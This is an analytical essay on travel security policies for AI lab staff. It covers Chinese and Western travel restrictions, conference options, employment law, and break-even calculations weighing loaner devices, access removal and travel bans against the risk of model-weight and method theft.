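Few technology companies publish their travel rules. GitLab's *Travel Safety and Security* does not allow staff to take company devices to countries under a US embargo, or to work from those countries, "under any circumstances". The rule is based on trade law rather than the risk of theft, so it doesn't cover China, which is not under a general US embargo.

An informal Gartner poll, *What controls do you have for employees traveling to China?*, gives some idea of how common such measures are. Of the 117 respondents, 59% said their organisation sent all traffic through a company VPN, 53% that it removed access to critical systems, and 37% that it lent laptops and wiped them on return. The poll is undated and its participants chose to take part, so the percentages may be far off for companies in general. Among these respondents, though, removing access was more common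 than lending laptops, and it also costs almost nothing and protects model weights better.

Taiwan goes further than these employers by requiring some people to get official approval before visiting mainland China. Under amendments passed by its legislature in 2022, the requirement covers people working on designated core technologies in projects with substantial government funding, and it continues for a period after they leave that work. The restriction depends on the kind of work a person does, regardless of their origin, and an engineer can find out about it before accepting the job. It can miss someone with equally valuable knowledge whose employer takes no public money.

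### China's controls on its own AI staff

The Chinese state imposes the most extensive known restrictions on AI researchers' travel. In early 2025, officials in Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang province warned AI executives to avoid the United States but did not formally ban travel there, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in GZERO Media's *China warns AI executives over US travel*. The officials feared leaks, and also that the United States might detain the executives and use them as leverage in negotiations.

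Around the same time, staff at DeepSeek began handing their passports to their employer, according to The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*. The justification was that their work might give them access to state or commercial secrets. The outlet notes that people described this sometimes as company policy and sometimes as government guidance, and that in practice it was hard to tell which. Chinese state companies have long held the passports of senior executives, but private companies do not usually do so.

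By May 2026, the Chinese government had begun requiring some AI staff at private firms, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, to get approval before going abroad. According to a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times and based on unnamed sources, the authorities select individuals by their importance to the country rather than by rank or employer alone. Those selected include founders, researchers and executives. Some engineers had previously only needed to report their trips.

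In September 2026 the government reportedly extended the requirement to some executives' spouses and children. Bloomberg's sources, cited in The Business Times, said officials had already notified several people and planned to add more over time. The sources didn't know whether the rule affected the families of everyone already on the list.

Bloomberg's unnamed sources say these approvals are meant to prevent technology leaks and the loss of talent, but the industry ministry didn't respond to questions about either report. The State Council has said publicly that the separate exit rules of September 2026 are meant to protect "national sovereignty, security, and development interests". Dylan Loh, a political scientist in Singapore, told AFP that the rules also signal that China will act against leaks, according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*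 (2026).

China may soon restrict more of what its engineers can take abroad. *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes a draft that would add 23 AI technologies to the country's export-control list. The draft would cover core technology, including weights and source code, for models that rank among the world's top ten on certain measures, or that have at least two trillion parameters and were trained on what China calls "important data". Open-source technology and public research would be exempt. Because breaking export rules can lead to an exit ban, engineers at affected companies would have more reason to avoid technical conversations abroad, or to stay home.

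The main reported harm is to recruitment. The Straits Times warns that the curbs could make it harder for Chinese AI companies to hire and keep people, and that ambitious engineers may have to choose between staying in China and leaving earlier in their careers. Early departures would defeat the purpose of the curbs, since an engineer who leaves before she is important enough for the list may never return. There are no figures for either effect, and because the approvals are so recent, the effects may take years to appear.

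A Western company has less power over its staff but could produce a similar effect. If promotion to the team that trains its best model means giving up visits to China, a researcher with parents in Chengdu may turn the promotion down or join a competitor with looser rules. The company should tell her about the restriction before she accepts the post. It should also keep its list of restricted people confidential, because the list identifies those who know the most.

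### An invitation to Shanghai

Suppose a conference in Shanghai accepts a paper by a researcher who also works on her company's next model. The paper describes older methods, which the company has agreed to publish.

The company can let an employee attend a conference with a clean laptop and a temporary account. She can hear people's questions, see the other posters and have dinner with researchers whose work she has only read. This protects the company's files and systems well, but she could still reveal what she remembers or be detained. The company therefore relies on her judgement in conversation and on officials leaving her alone. She also loses most of a week's normal work.

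Instead of the researcher, the company could send a co-author who knows only the published part of the work. He can't reveal the training recipe, but he will also learn less on the trip, because a passing remark about a failed method means most to someone who has tried the same thing. The researcher loses the credit for presenting her own work, which may matter a great deal to her if she is early in her career. The co-author also takes on some of her risk, because officials who want leverage over the company may not care how little he knows about the model.

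Speaking by video is the cheapest option. A 10 a.m. session in Shanghai is at 7 p.m. the previous evening in San Francisco, so she can speak live and answer questions. If the organisers use their own video program, she can run it on a laptop that holds no company data. She should expect somebody to record everything, and export rules still apply to what she tells an audience in China. She would miss the conversations between sessions, which are the main reason many researchers attend. The visitors who toured Chinese AI labs in 2026 learned about the country's internet regulator late one evening, in the kind of conversation that rarely happens on a video call. Some conferences also require an author to attend in person.

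She could instead meet a few of the Chinese researchers in Singapore. Chinese police can't search her devices there, and she can choose whom she talks to. But she would lose the rest of the audience, and the people she most wants to see may no longer be able to come. Those important enough to need Beijing's approval to travel may not get it, and applying to meet an American AI company could bring them unwelcome attention. Intelligence services also operate in third countries, so she would still need to protect her laptop.

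Companies can avoid the trip by hosting the meeting at home. In October 2026, a Beijing-based AI safety group met OpenAI employees in San Francisco and discussed China's approach to AI safety and whether countries could coordinate to slow down advanced AI development, according to *Chinese AI Safety Delegation Briefs OpenAI Staff in San Francisco* (2026), a report by the small local outlet Focal News. Hosting spared the OpenAI staff the risks of travel, though not every risk of meeting foreign visitors. The visitors took on the travel risk instead, including a possible device search on arrival.

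The company can also decline the invitation. Then nobody can search, question or detain its researcher in Shanghai, but the company learns only what others publish about the conference. One refusal probably makes little difference, but if the company refuses every invitation for several years, it will know Chinese AI research only through papers and the press.

Whether a company should approve a trip, and whom it should send, depends largely on the trip's purpose. A video talk works nearly as well as a visit for presenting results that are already public. If the company wants to learn how Chinese teams work, it has to send someone who can understand what those teams say. For talks about safety, it can send policy staff who have never seen the training code, or propose meeting elsewhere. A company that decides only by destination will refuse some useful trips and approve others that a video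 call could have replaced.

### Holidays and family visits

A company owns its laptops and controls its accounts, so it can prohibit staff from taking the laptops or using the accounts on holiday. BlackRock reportedly bars staff from accessing its network during private trips to China. Berkeley Lab's *Technology Use During Foreign Travel Requirements* applies the laboratory's device ban to private travel too. Neither of these rules restricts where staff may go on holiday.

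Forbidding the visit itself is much harder to justify. Some American states limit an employer's power over lawful activities outside work. New York, for example, protects what employees do for recreation in their own time, with exceptions that include some conflicts with the employer's trade secrets. An employment lawyer would need to judge how this applies to a researcher who visits Shanghai against her company's wishes, and the answer may differ in California or London.

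A company can ask staff to report private trips in advance, which is less restrictive than banning them. Americans with security clearances already have to report theirs. Advance notice lets the company suspend access for staff who work with model weights or unpublished methods while they are away. The company should use the reports only for practical steps like this, because staff who expect questions about their loyalty will stop reporting, and their accounts will stay open while they are in a high-risk country.

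A company may still want a few employees to avoid even private visits. It can offer to pay for them to meet their families in Singapore or California instead. A couple of flights and a week in a hotel cost a few thousand dollars, which is little compared with a senior researcher's salary. The offer won't help if an employee's father is too ill to travel or the United States refuses him a visa, and the employee should remain free to say no.

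### Nationality and the journey home

American employers, except small ones, may not discriminate by national origin in the terms and conditions of employment. In *Muldrow v. City of St. Louis* (2024), a case about a police officer's transfer, the Supreme Court held that an employee must show that the treatment caused some harm, but not that the harm was significant. If a company sends everyone on a research team to a conference except the two people born in China, either of them might well be able to show some harm.

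A rule based on access is legally safer and fits the risk better. If a Chinese-born researcher and a colleague from Ohio know the same training recipe, the company's rules for their business trips should be the same. The legal danger they face in China may differ if she is still a Chinese citizen. The company should explain this to her and, once she understands the risk, let her decide whether to go. It shouldn't keep her at home for her own protection if her colleague may travel.

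A travel rule that doesn't mention nationality can still affect mainly one group. A ban on private trips to China would hardly affect an employee from Ohio, but it could keep a colleague with parents in China from seeing them for years. American law allows employees to challenge some neutral rules that have unequal effects, and the employer then has to show that the rule is necessary for the business. Limits on devices and logins are much easier to justify this way than limits on family visits.

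When OpenAI tightened its security in 2025, some insiders and observers feared that the new rules could alienate employees of Asian descent or lead to scrutiny based on nationality, according to Design & Reuse, a trade outlet that drew on Financial Times reporting. The available account doesn't show that either happened. But staff have little reason to believe that origin plays no part if their company doesn't explain how it chooses whom to restrict.

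Governments sometimes require employers to distinguish between staff by nationality. On 12 June 2026 Anthropic announced that the US government had ordered it to suspend foreign nationals' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that the order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, wherever they were, and advises AI developers to consider whether they need controls that check users' nationality. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that Anthropic shut off both models for all customers to ensure compliance. Employers may generally distinguish by nationality where the law requires it. An order about access to certain models does not justify keeping foreign staff away from conferences, though it may affect what they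 can access there.

Foreign staff who live in the United States also face risks when they return. A visa holder who refuses a device search risks being denied entry, and she can run into trouble for reasons unrelated to her devices. The NSF SECURE Center mentions Kseniia Petrova, a Russian researcher returning from France, whom customs officers at Boston's airport detained after they found undeclared frog embryo samples in her luggage. Her trip would have counted as safe under a travel policy based only on the risk in the destination.

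Paperwork prevents some of these problems. An employee on an H-1B visa, the usual one for skilled workers, should carry her approval notice and proof that she still has the job. A visiting scholar on a J-1 visa needs her programme sponsor's signature before she leaves. Mondaq adds that foreign employees should be ready to explain why they are travelling. The company can prepare a short letter that gives the reason and names someone who will confirm it by phone.

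Visas can also change which conference option is best. Some H-1B holders with an expired visa stamp can return from a trip of less than 30 days to Canada or Mexico without a new stamp, but would need one to return from Singapore. Applying for one could keep a researcher away for weeks, so Toronto may be a better meeting place for her even if Singapore suits everyone else. She may also prefer not to travel while an application for permanent residence is pending. The company should let her turn down any trip without giving a reason, and give those who stay home other chances to present their work.

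## What the protection costs and what it buys

A company can take every precaution for a researcher's trip to Shanghai and still not know whether the precautions were worth the money and time. A short calculation helps, even though one of its inputs is unknown.

### The break-even test

Let p be the chance that someone compromises the traveller or her devices on one trip if the company does nothing, and let V be the loss if that happens. A protection that removes a share r of the risk then saves r × p × V on an average trip. If it costs c, it is worth having when

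r × p × V > c

Few companies can estimate p. They can instead work out the break-even probability, the chance of compromise per trip above which a protection is worth its cost:

break-even probability = c / (r × V)

The company then only has to judge whether the real chance is higher or lower than this figure, which is usually easier than estimating the chance itself.

Suppose a loaner laptop and phone cost $1,500 per trip and remove 70% of the risk of a compromise. If a compromise would cost the company $100 million, the loaners are worth their cost when the chance of a compromise on a trip without them is above 1,500 / (0.7 × 100,000,000), or about 1 in 47,000. If a compromise would cost $1 million, the threshold is about 1 in 470. All these inputs are assumptions.

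The company could also forbid the trip. Assume that this costs it $50,000 in lost contacts and ideas, and removes all the risk. A loaner would already remove 70% of the risk, so the ban removes only the other 30%. With $100 million at stake, the ban breaks even when the chance of loss on an unprotected trip is 50,000 / (0.3 × 100,000,000), or 1 in 600. A company that compared the ban with no protection would get 1 in 2,000, and might forbid trips for which a loaner is enough.

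If the real chance is 1 in 5,000, for example, the loaner costs $1,500 and saves $14,000 on average. The ban saves another $6,000 on average but costs $50,000. The company should therefore lend her the devices and let her travel.

Disagreement about V affects the break-even probability much more than disagreement about r. People who disagree about how well a loaner works might put r at 0.3 or 0.9, which changes the break-even probability by a factor of three, but they could easily disagree about V by a factor of a hundred.

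### Estimating the cost and the loss

The $1,500 for a loaner could include $300 for hardware, if a laptop and phone cost $2,400 together and last for eight trips. Four hours of an IT specialist's time at $100 an hour would add $400, and four hours of the researcher's time at $200 an hour would add $800. These figures are assumptions too, but staff time will probably cost more than the hardware at most companies. The University of Maine's *Travel Guidance* suggests low-cost loaners so that travellers don't risk losing more valuable equipment. Cheaper hardware would save little here, and a cheap laptop that wastes an hour of the researcher's time a day would cost more than it saves.

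If the company values a senior researcher's time at $1,000 an hour, the loaner costs $4,700 and breaks even at about 1 in 15,000. So the people with the most valuable secrets are also the most expensive to protect, but for them V usually rises faster than c.

V is harder to estimate. In the Xu case, the judge put the intended loss to GE at about $50 million, using a deliberately cautious assumption. For AI, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report, gives some figures on what a thief might save. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on computing for the final training run of its V3 model. That excludes earlier research and failed experiments, and analysts put the company's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million. Someone who stole the weights would save the cost of the run and much of the research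 but would still need chips to serve the model to many users.

The value of a stolen lead depends on how fast the field moves. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Suppose a competitor plans to spend $200 million on a training run and steals a complete recipe that is eight months ahead of his own. He could then get the same model for about $100 million, saving about $100 million. That saving is a reasonable example for V, though it isn't the same as the victim's loss. The victim may lose customers worth more than that, or nearly nothing if the thief never uses the recipe.

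The loss also depends on who the thief is. Someone who can't use a stolen recipe may still sell it to a better-equipped buyer, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out, but an ordinary thief usually wants only the laptop. To use invented figures, if an ordinary theft happens on one trip in 200 and costs $3,000, the expected loss is $15 per trip. If a state steals a secret worth $100 million on one trip in 5,000, the expected loss is $20,000 per trip. Nearly all the expected loss in this example comes from an event that most companies will never knowingly experience.

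Studies of lost laptops are of limited use here. The University of Maine cites a 2010 study, sponsored by the chip maker Intel, which found that about a third of lost laptops disappeared while their owners were travelling and that 95% of all the lost laptops were never recovered. The first figure can't be converted into a chance of loss per trip without the number of trips. Encryption has also become much more common on work laptops since the study. The university lists a data breach investigation, lost intellectual property and legal expenses among the possible costs of a loss. A company that loses an encrypted loaner containing one set of slides will avoid most of these costs and pay mainly for a new laptop.

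A trip can cost the company money even if nothing is stolen. The University of Maine warns that breaking American export law can lead to criminal fines of up to $1 million per violation and up to 20 years in prison. Traveling with a clean device that holds no controlled files also removes most of this risk.

### Why there is no rate for hotel rooms

There seems to be no public figure for how often someone enters a traveller's hotel room and copies or alters her devices. The University of Maine, citing the National Counterintelligence and Security Center, says that hotel rooms in some countries "are often searched", but gives no number.

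Calculating the rate of intrusions per trip requires a count of each. Intruders have strong reasons to hide what they did, and victims often can't tell that anything happened. A company that does discover an intrusion may keep quiet to protect its reputation or an investigation. Nobody collects trip counts across companies either.

An estimate based on known attacks would be too low. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the RAND report that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extend, notes that most intrusions by sophisticated hacking groups last for years before anyone discovers them. Many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. These experts presumably had access to secret information, but outsiders can't check what they say.

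A company can't settle the matter from its own experience either. Suppose its staff make 500 trips to high-risk jurisdictions and it finds no compromised device. By the statistical rule of three, the true rate of compromise could still be as high as about 3 in 500, or 0.6%, at 95% confidence. If the company's examinations detect only one compromise in five, that limit rises to 3%. To show that the rate is below the loaner's break-even point of 1 in 47,000, the company would need about 140,000 trips without a compromise, even if its examinations never missed one.

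Border searches are the exception, because the United States publishes a count. Officers search devices on about one in 7,600 entries. With $100 million at stake, a loaner device would pay for itself at the US border if about one search in six led to the loss of the company's secrets. An American company has little reason to expect that rate of loss from searches by its own government. A Chinese company might estimate a higher risk, particularly if officers seem to single out its staff.

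For most other risks, a company has to rely on judgement. A security chief might think that a state compromises one in 1,000 visiting AI researchers, while a colleague thinks it is one in 20,000. If they accept the other assumptions, both should still approve the loaner and oppose the ban. They need to argue about the probability only when the answer would change what the company does.

### Three travellers

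Suppose a company sends three people to the same conference. An engineer has an account that can read the weights of the company's best model. A researcher knows how the company trained that model but can't access the weights. An event planner looks after the company's stand and has neither that access nor that knowledge.

In this example, each loaner comes with a temporary account that can't access code or weights. In the table, we assume the loaner costs $1,500 and banning the trip costs $50,000 for all three.

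| Traveller | Assumed loss | Share of risk the loaner and account remove | Loaner breaks even at | Ban on top breaks even at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer with weight access | $100 million | 90% | 1 in 60,000 | 1 in 200 |
| Researcher who knows the training methods | $100 million | 40% | 1 in 27,000 | 1 in 1,200 |
| Event planner | $1 million | 90% | 1 in 600 | 1 in 2 |

The engineer is the easiest to protect, because most of the danger comes from her login. Once the company has removed her access, sending her is about as safe as sending many people with much less sensitive jobs. Officers could still pressure her to ask a colleague at home to restore it, so the colleague needs a rule against doing so while she is away.

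The same measures help the researcher less because they protect her notes, old messages and draft papers but not what she remembers. The 40% in the table is a guess, but no improvement to the laptop could raise the figure to 90%.

The company can help a travelling researcher by preparing her for conversations, sending a colleague with her, or sending a co-author in her place. It can also limit how many people know the whole recipe for a model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call such compartmentalisation the central principle for protecting algorithmic secrets. If one team knows the data mix and another knows the architecture, nobody can reveal both. Unlike a travel rule, this also helps when someone resigns or says too much at a party at home. But AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas, so compartmentalisation may slow research every day, not just during trips.

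The event planner mainly needs ordinary security. Her loaner justifies its $1,500 cost only if the chance of compromise is above 1 in 600, which is plausible in some places and doubtful in many. A cheaper measure, such as removing her access to internal plans for the week, would often be enough. Banning her trip would make sense only if the company expected a compromise on about half her trips.

With these assumptions, a travel ban is six times easier to justify for the researcher than for the engineer, even though the engineer has access to the model weights, the company's most valuable file. A policy that restricts travel only for people with access to weights would restrict the engineer instead of the researcher. Many senior staff are in both positions, and removing their access still leaves them in the researcher's position.

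### Travel among RAND's attack routes

RAND's 2024 report lists 38 ways to steal model weights in nine categories, from software flaws and stolen passwords to bribery and armed break-ins. Travel isn't a category, and the closest entry is physical access to devices outside the company's premises, which covers hotel rooms, employees' homes and laptops in public places.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues kept the nine categories and extended the list to 44 routes for algorithmic secrets. Several of the additions could easily happen on a trip, such as elicitation (drawing secrets out of someone in apparently innocent conversation) and looking over someone's shoulder at a screen. They cite a 2016 experiment in which testers tried to read sensitive information off screens and desks in 46 companies. The testers succeeded in 91% of attempts, and about half of the attempts took less than 15 minutes.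 They were inside offices, so the figure doesn't transfer to aeroplanes and conference halls, but people there sit at least as close together, and a privacy filter costs very little.

Neither RAND list gives travel's share of the total risk. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center lists international travel as one of seven routes to a company's assets, along with insiders, hacking, physical theft, investment, foreign laws and suppliers, but that doesn't mean travel makes up a seventh of the risk. The lists are a useful reminder that a company with excellent loaner laptops can still lose the same secret through a bribed employee or a careless supplier.

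For the second report, twenty experts rated how feasible each route was. They considered some routes feasible even for amateurs, including exposed passwords, misconfigured systems and former employees, none of which requires travel. They were most worried about human intelligence (getting secrets from people instead of computers), and the risks they mentioned included conference talks and casual conversations. Their ranking is the informed opinion of a small group with a security background, not a measurement. Three of the twenty had expertise in human intelligence and only one in AI research.

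RAND also defines five security levels, each meant to stop a more capable attacker than the one before. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues apply the same scale to algorithmic secrets.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Attacker's budget for one operation | Measures that matter for travel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Up to $1,000 | Monitoring software on laptops |
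| 2 | A skilled professional looking for easy targets | Up to $10,000 | Encrypted laptops, managed phones, sharing only with those who need to know |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Up to $1 million | No personal devices or USB sticks for AI research |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading states | Up to $10 million | Approval for foreign trips, no access to secrets while travelling |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Up to $1 billion | Some destinations forbidden for some roles, no remote work on secrets |

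In RAND's framework, restrictions on where people may travel first appear at level 4, and at level 5 staff might have to live on or near the site. An important protection for travellers comes much earlier, at level 2, which keeps model weights on servers and off laptops.

Companies below level 4 also need to think about travel. RAND's 2024 analysis mostly assumes that a foreign state has to steal in secret, but it warns that protecting weights is much harder for companies based in countries whose intelligence services use state power on their own soil. A researcher who travels to such a country is in a similar position during her visit. She may face a level 4 attacker while her company has protected itself only against criminals. The company can remove her access for the trip without bringing its whole office up to level 4.

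The experts disagreed about whether the benefits of the stricter measures justify the costs, though both sides mostly accepted that strong security was expensive and that the threat was real. The answer depends on the same inputs as the break-even test, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave the decision to each company.

### When the attacker has another way in

The break-even test assumes that a secret the company protects on a trip stays secret. But an intruder who finds only an empty laptop in the hotel room may try something else. If he would get the same material another way half the time, the protection prevents only half the losses it seems to prevent. More generally, if s is the chance that he would succeed by another route, the saving is

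r × p × V × (1 − s)

At s = 0.5, the chance of compromise has to be twice as high before a protection is worth its cost:

| Protection | Loss | If he has no other route | If he succeeds another way half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loaner | $100 million | 1 in 47,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Loaner | $1 million | 1 in 470 | 1 in 230 |
| Ban on top of a loaner | $100 million | 1 in 600 | 1 in 300 |

If an attacker stopped by the ban would succeed elsewhere nine times out of ten, the risk per trip must be ten times as high for the ban to break even. That puts the threshold at 1 in 60, and few trips can be that dangerous.

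A state usually has alternatives. By RAND's figures, a previously unknown software flaw costs between $10,000 and $2.5 million, which is within a level 4 attacker's budget. States also reuse the tools they develop, so another attempt costs them much less than the first. A thief with a total budget of a few hundred dollars has fewer options, but is also less likely to target an AI researcher in Shanghai.

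The value of s probably differs between weights and methods. If the company guards its servers well, an attacker who fails to get the engineer's login may have no other practical way to copy the weights. But a competitor can learn a method by hiring someone who knows it, and another laboratory may discover it independently within weeks. If three companies will publish a method by spring, protecting it with a travel ban has almost no benefit, however valuable the method is today.

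The delay may still be worth something. If an attacker needs another eight months to get a training recipe, the recipe will be older by then, and the computing needed for the same result may have halved. A company could account for this by lowering s. For example, if the later theft would do only half as much damage, the company could set s to 0.5 even if the attacker is certain to succeed eventually.

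Travel protection is worth more to a company that is already secure at home. If a company leaves passwords in its code and lets every employee read its training recipes, a spy doesn't need to wait for someone to visit Shanghai. That company should spend its next $50,000 on fixing those problems. Once it has fixed them, a week in a foreign hotel may become the easiest way in. This seems a good reason for RAND to put travel limits at levels 4 and 5, where the company has already closed most of the easier routes.

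### Does a very large loss justify every measure?

Some people would say $100 million is far too low a value for the weights of a frontier model. If a stolen model could help someone build weapons, or decide a contest between great powers, the loss might be $100 billion or too great to price. At $100 billion, the travel ban breaks even at 1 in 600,000 and the loaner at 1 in 47 million. Nearly every precaution would then pass the test, even a ban on trips to low-risk places such as Toronto.

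The arithmetic is right, but the company can't use it to decide what to do first. Its money, security staff and researchers' patience are limited, so it should rank measures by how much risk they remove per dollar and start at the top. V multiplies the benefit of every measure that protects the same secret, so it doesn't affect their ranking.

This table splits the loaner package into its parts and adds an hour for the traveller and her manager to agree on what she can discuss. The shares are again assumptions, and each is a share of the original risk.

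| Measure | Cost per trip | Engineer: risk removed | Engineer: points per $100 | Researcher: risk removed | Researcher: points per $100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove access to weights and code | $100 | 80% | 80 | 25% | 25 |
| Prepare for conversations | $400 | 5% | 1.3 | 20% | 5 |
| Lend a clean laptop and phone | $1,400 | 10% | 0.7 | 15% | 1.1 |
| Ban the trip | $50,000 | 5% | 0.01 | 40% | 0.08 |

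Removing access is by far the best use of money for both travellers. An engineer can do it in a few minutes, and it works even if the traveller forgets every other rule. For the researcher, an hour's conversation with her manager removes more risk than the clean devices do, at less than a third of the cost. Companies may easily overlook the conversation because, unlike a loaner programme, it has no budget or inventory.

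The ban ranks last for both, but it still removes 40% of the researcher's risk, which no measure above it in the table can do. The company should spend in the order of the ranking, and V determines how far down the list to go. If V really is $100 billion, the company should eventually forbid the researcher's most dangerous trips.

The same ranking should include measures outside the travel budget. Suppose a company faces a 5% chance of losing its weights this year, of which 0.5 percentage points come from 100 trips to high-risk jurisdictions. Loaner devices and temporary accounts cut the travel risk to 0.15 points. Banning the trips would cost $5 million and remove the remaining 0.15 points. If the company could instead spend $5 million on its servers and cut the other 4.5 points by a tenth, it would remove 0.45 points, three times as much. These figures are invented, but when most of the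 risk comes from sources other than travel, a modest security improvement at home can easily reduce risk more than a complete travel ban.

Much of the current work on stronger security for weights concerns the servers. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out a first version of a level 5 standard for AI data centres. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes buildings designed for running trained models, with strict separation between systems and data diodes, which let data pass in only one direction. If the weights can't leave the data centre, what an intruder finds on an engineer's laptop matters much less. But in 2024 RAND thought that nobody could yet use off-the-shelf products to protect an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. Until such data centres exist, limiting what a traveller's login can reach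 is a cheap partial substitute.

Using an enormous V creates another problem. If advanced AI is dangerous enough to make a theft cost $100 billion, then a conversation that helps American and Chinese researchers avoid an accident may also be worth far more than $50,000. Anyone who raises the cost of a theft for this reason without also raising the value of the trip is assuming that the trip has no value beyond the company's own business.

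### Losses that no budget shows

The $50,000 cost of a travel ban doesn't appear in any company's accounts. When a researcher stays home, the accounts show a saving on flights and a hotel, but not the loss of the ideas she would have heard and the people she would have met.

A rough estimate of a trip's value is better than counting it as zero. Suppose one trip in 50 gives a researcher an idea that saves the company $1 million in failed experiments, which averages $20,000 per trip. If one trip in 20 leads to a hire that saves the company $400,000 in recruiting costs or losses from an unfilled job, that adds another $20,000. A further $10,000 could represent the career benefit of presenting her work, for a total of $50,000. Each figure could be wrong by a factor of five, and some conferences are a waste of time. But having to write the figures down will at least make a manager notice that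 a first-year engineer's poster session and a week with the best Chinese laboratories differ in value.

The value of contact on AI safety is harder to estimate because most of the benefit goes to people outside the company. Concordia AI, the Beijing-based group that briefed OpenAI staff in October 2026, also met technology companies in New York and Washington and attended a private AI conference in Berkeley. Maxwell (2026), relaying Politico's reporting in *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area*, writes that American researchers particularly wanted to know whether China would consider slowing advanced AI development if the United States did the same. They also asked how seriously Chinese companies take the risks.

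A company that misjudges its competitors may rush a dangerous model because it believes they will never slow down. If a meeting corrects that mistake and prevents an accident, everyone benefits, but the company that paid for the meeting gets only a small part of the gain, so companies will tend to undervalue such contact. They may also undervalue protecting their model weights for the same reason, since much of the harm from a stolen model could fall on people who aren't their customers.

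Concordia's visit also shows how hosting can reduce the cost of declining a trip. If a meeting in San Francisco preserves $30,000 of the $50,000 that a ban would otherwise lose, the ban costs $20,000 and breaks even at a probability of about 1 in 1,500 instead of 1 in 600. A company that regularly invites foreign researchers can therefore be stricter about its own staff's travel. Maxwell reports that Google DeepMind has also taken part in discussions hosted by Concordia.

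Hosting replaces some meetings much better than others. The visitors to OpenAI came to talk about safety and policy, and could describe Chinese views without sharing any company's secrets. But engineers who need Beijing's permission to travel may not be able to come. Hosts will also learn less from a guest's summary of how a Chinese laboratory tests its models than they would from an afternoon there.

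Travel rules can also affect whether staff stay. If a strict ban raises the chance that a senior researcher resigns this year by one percentage point, and replacing her would cost $2 million, the ban's expected cost rises by $20,000 this year for her alone. Her departure may also create the kind of leak that the ban was supposed to prevent. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues included former employees among the routes they added for algorithmic secrets, because people take what they know with them and may not realise that some of it is confidential. A researcher barred from spending four days with Chinese competitors could leave to work for an American one for years.

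Staff also have to trust the company enough to follow its rules and report problems. If one traveller in five secretly takes her own laptop because the loaner is useless, the loaner programme removes a fifth less risk at much the same cost. Travellers who break the rules also won't report an odd conversation or a missing phone, because they would have to admit what they had been carrying.
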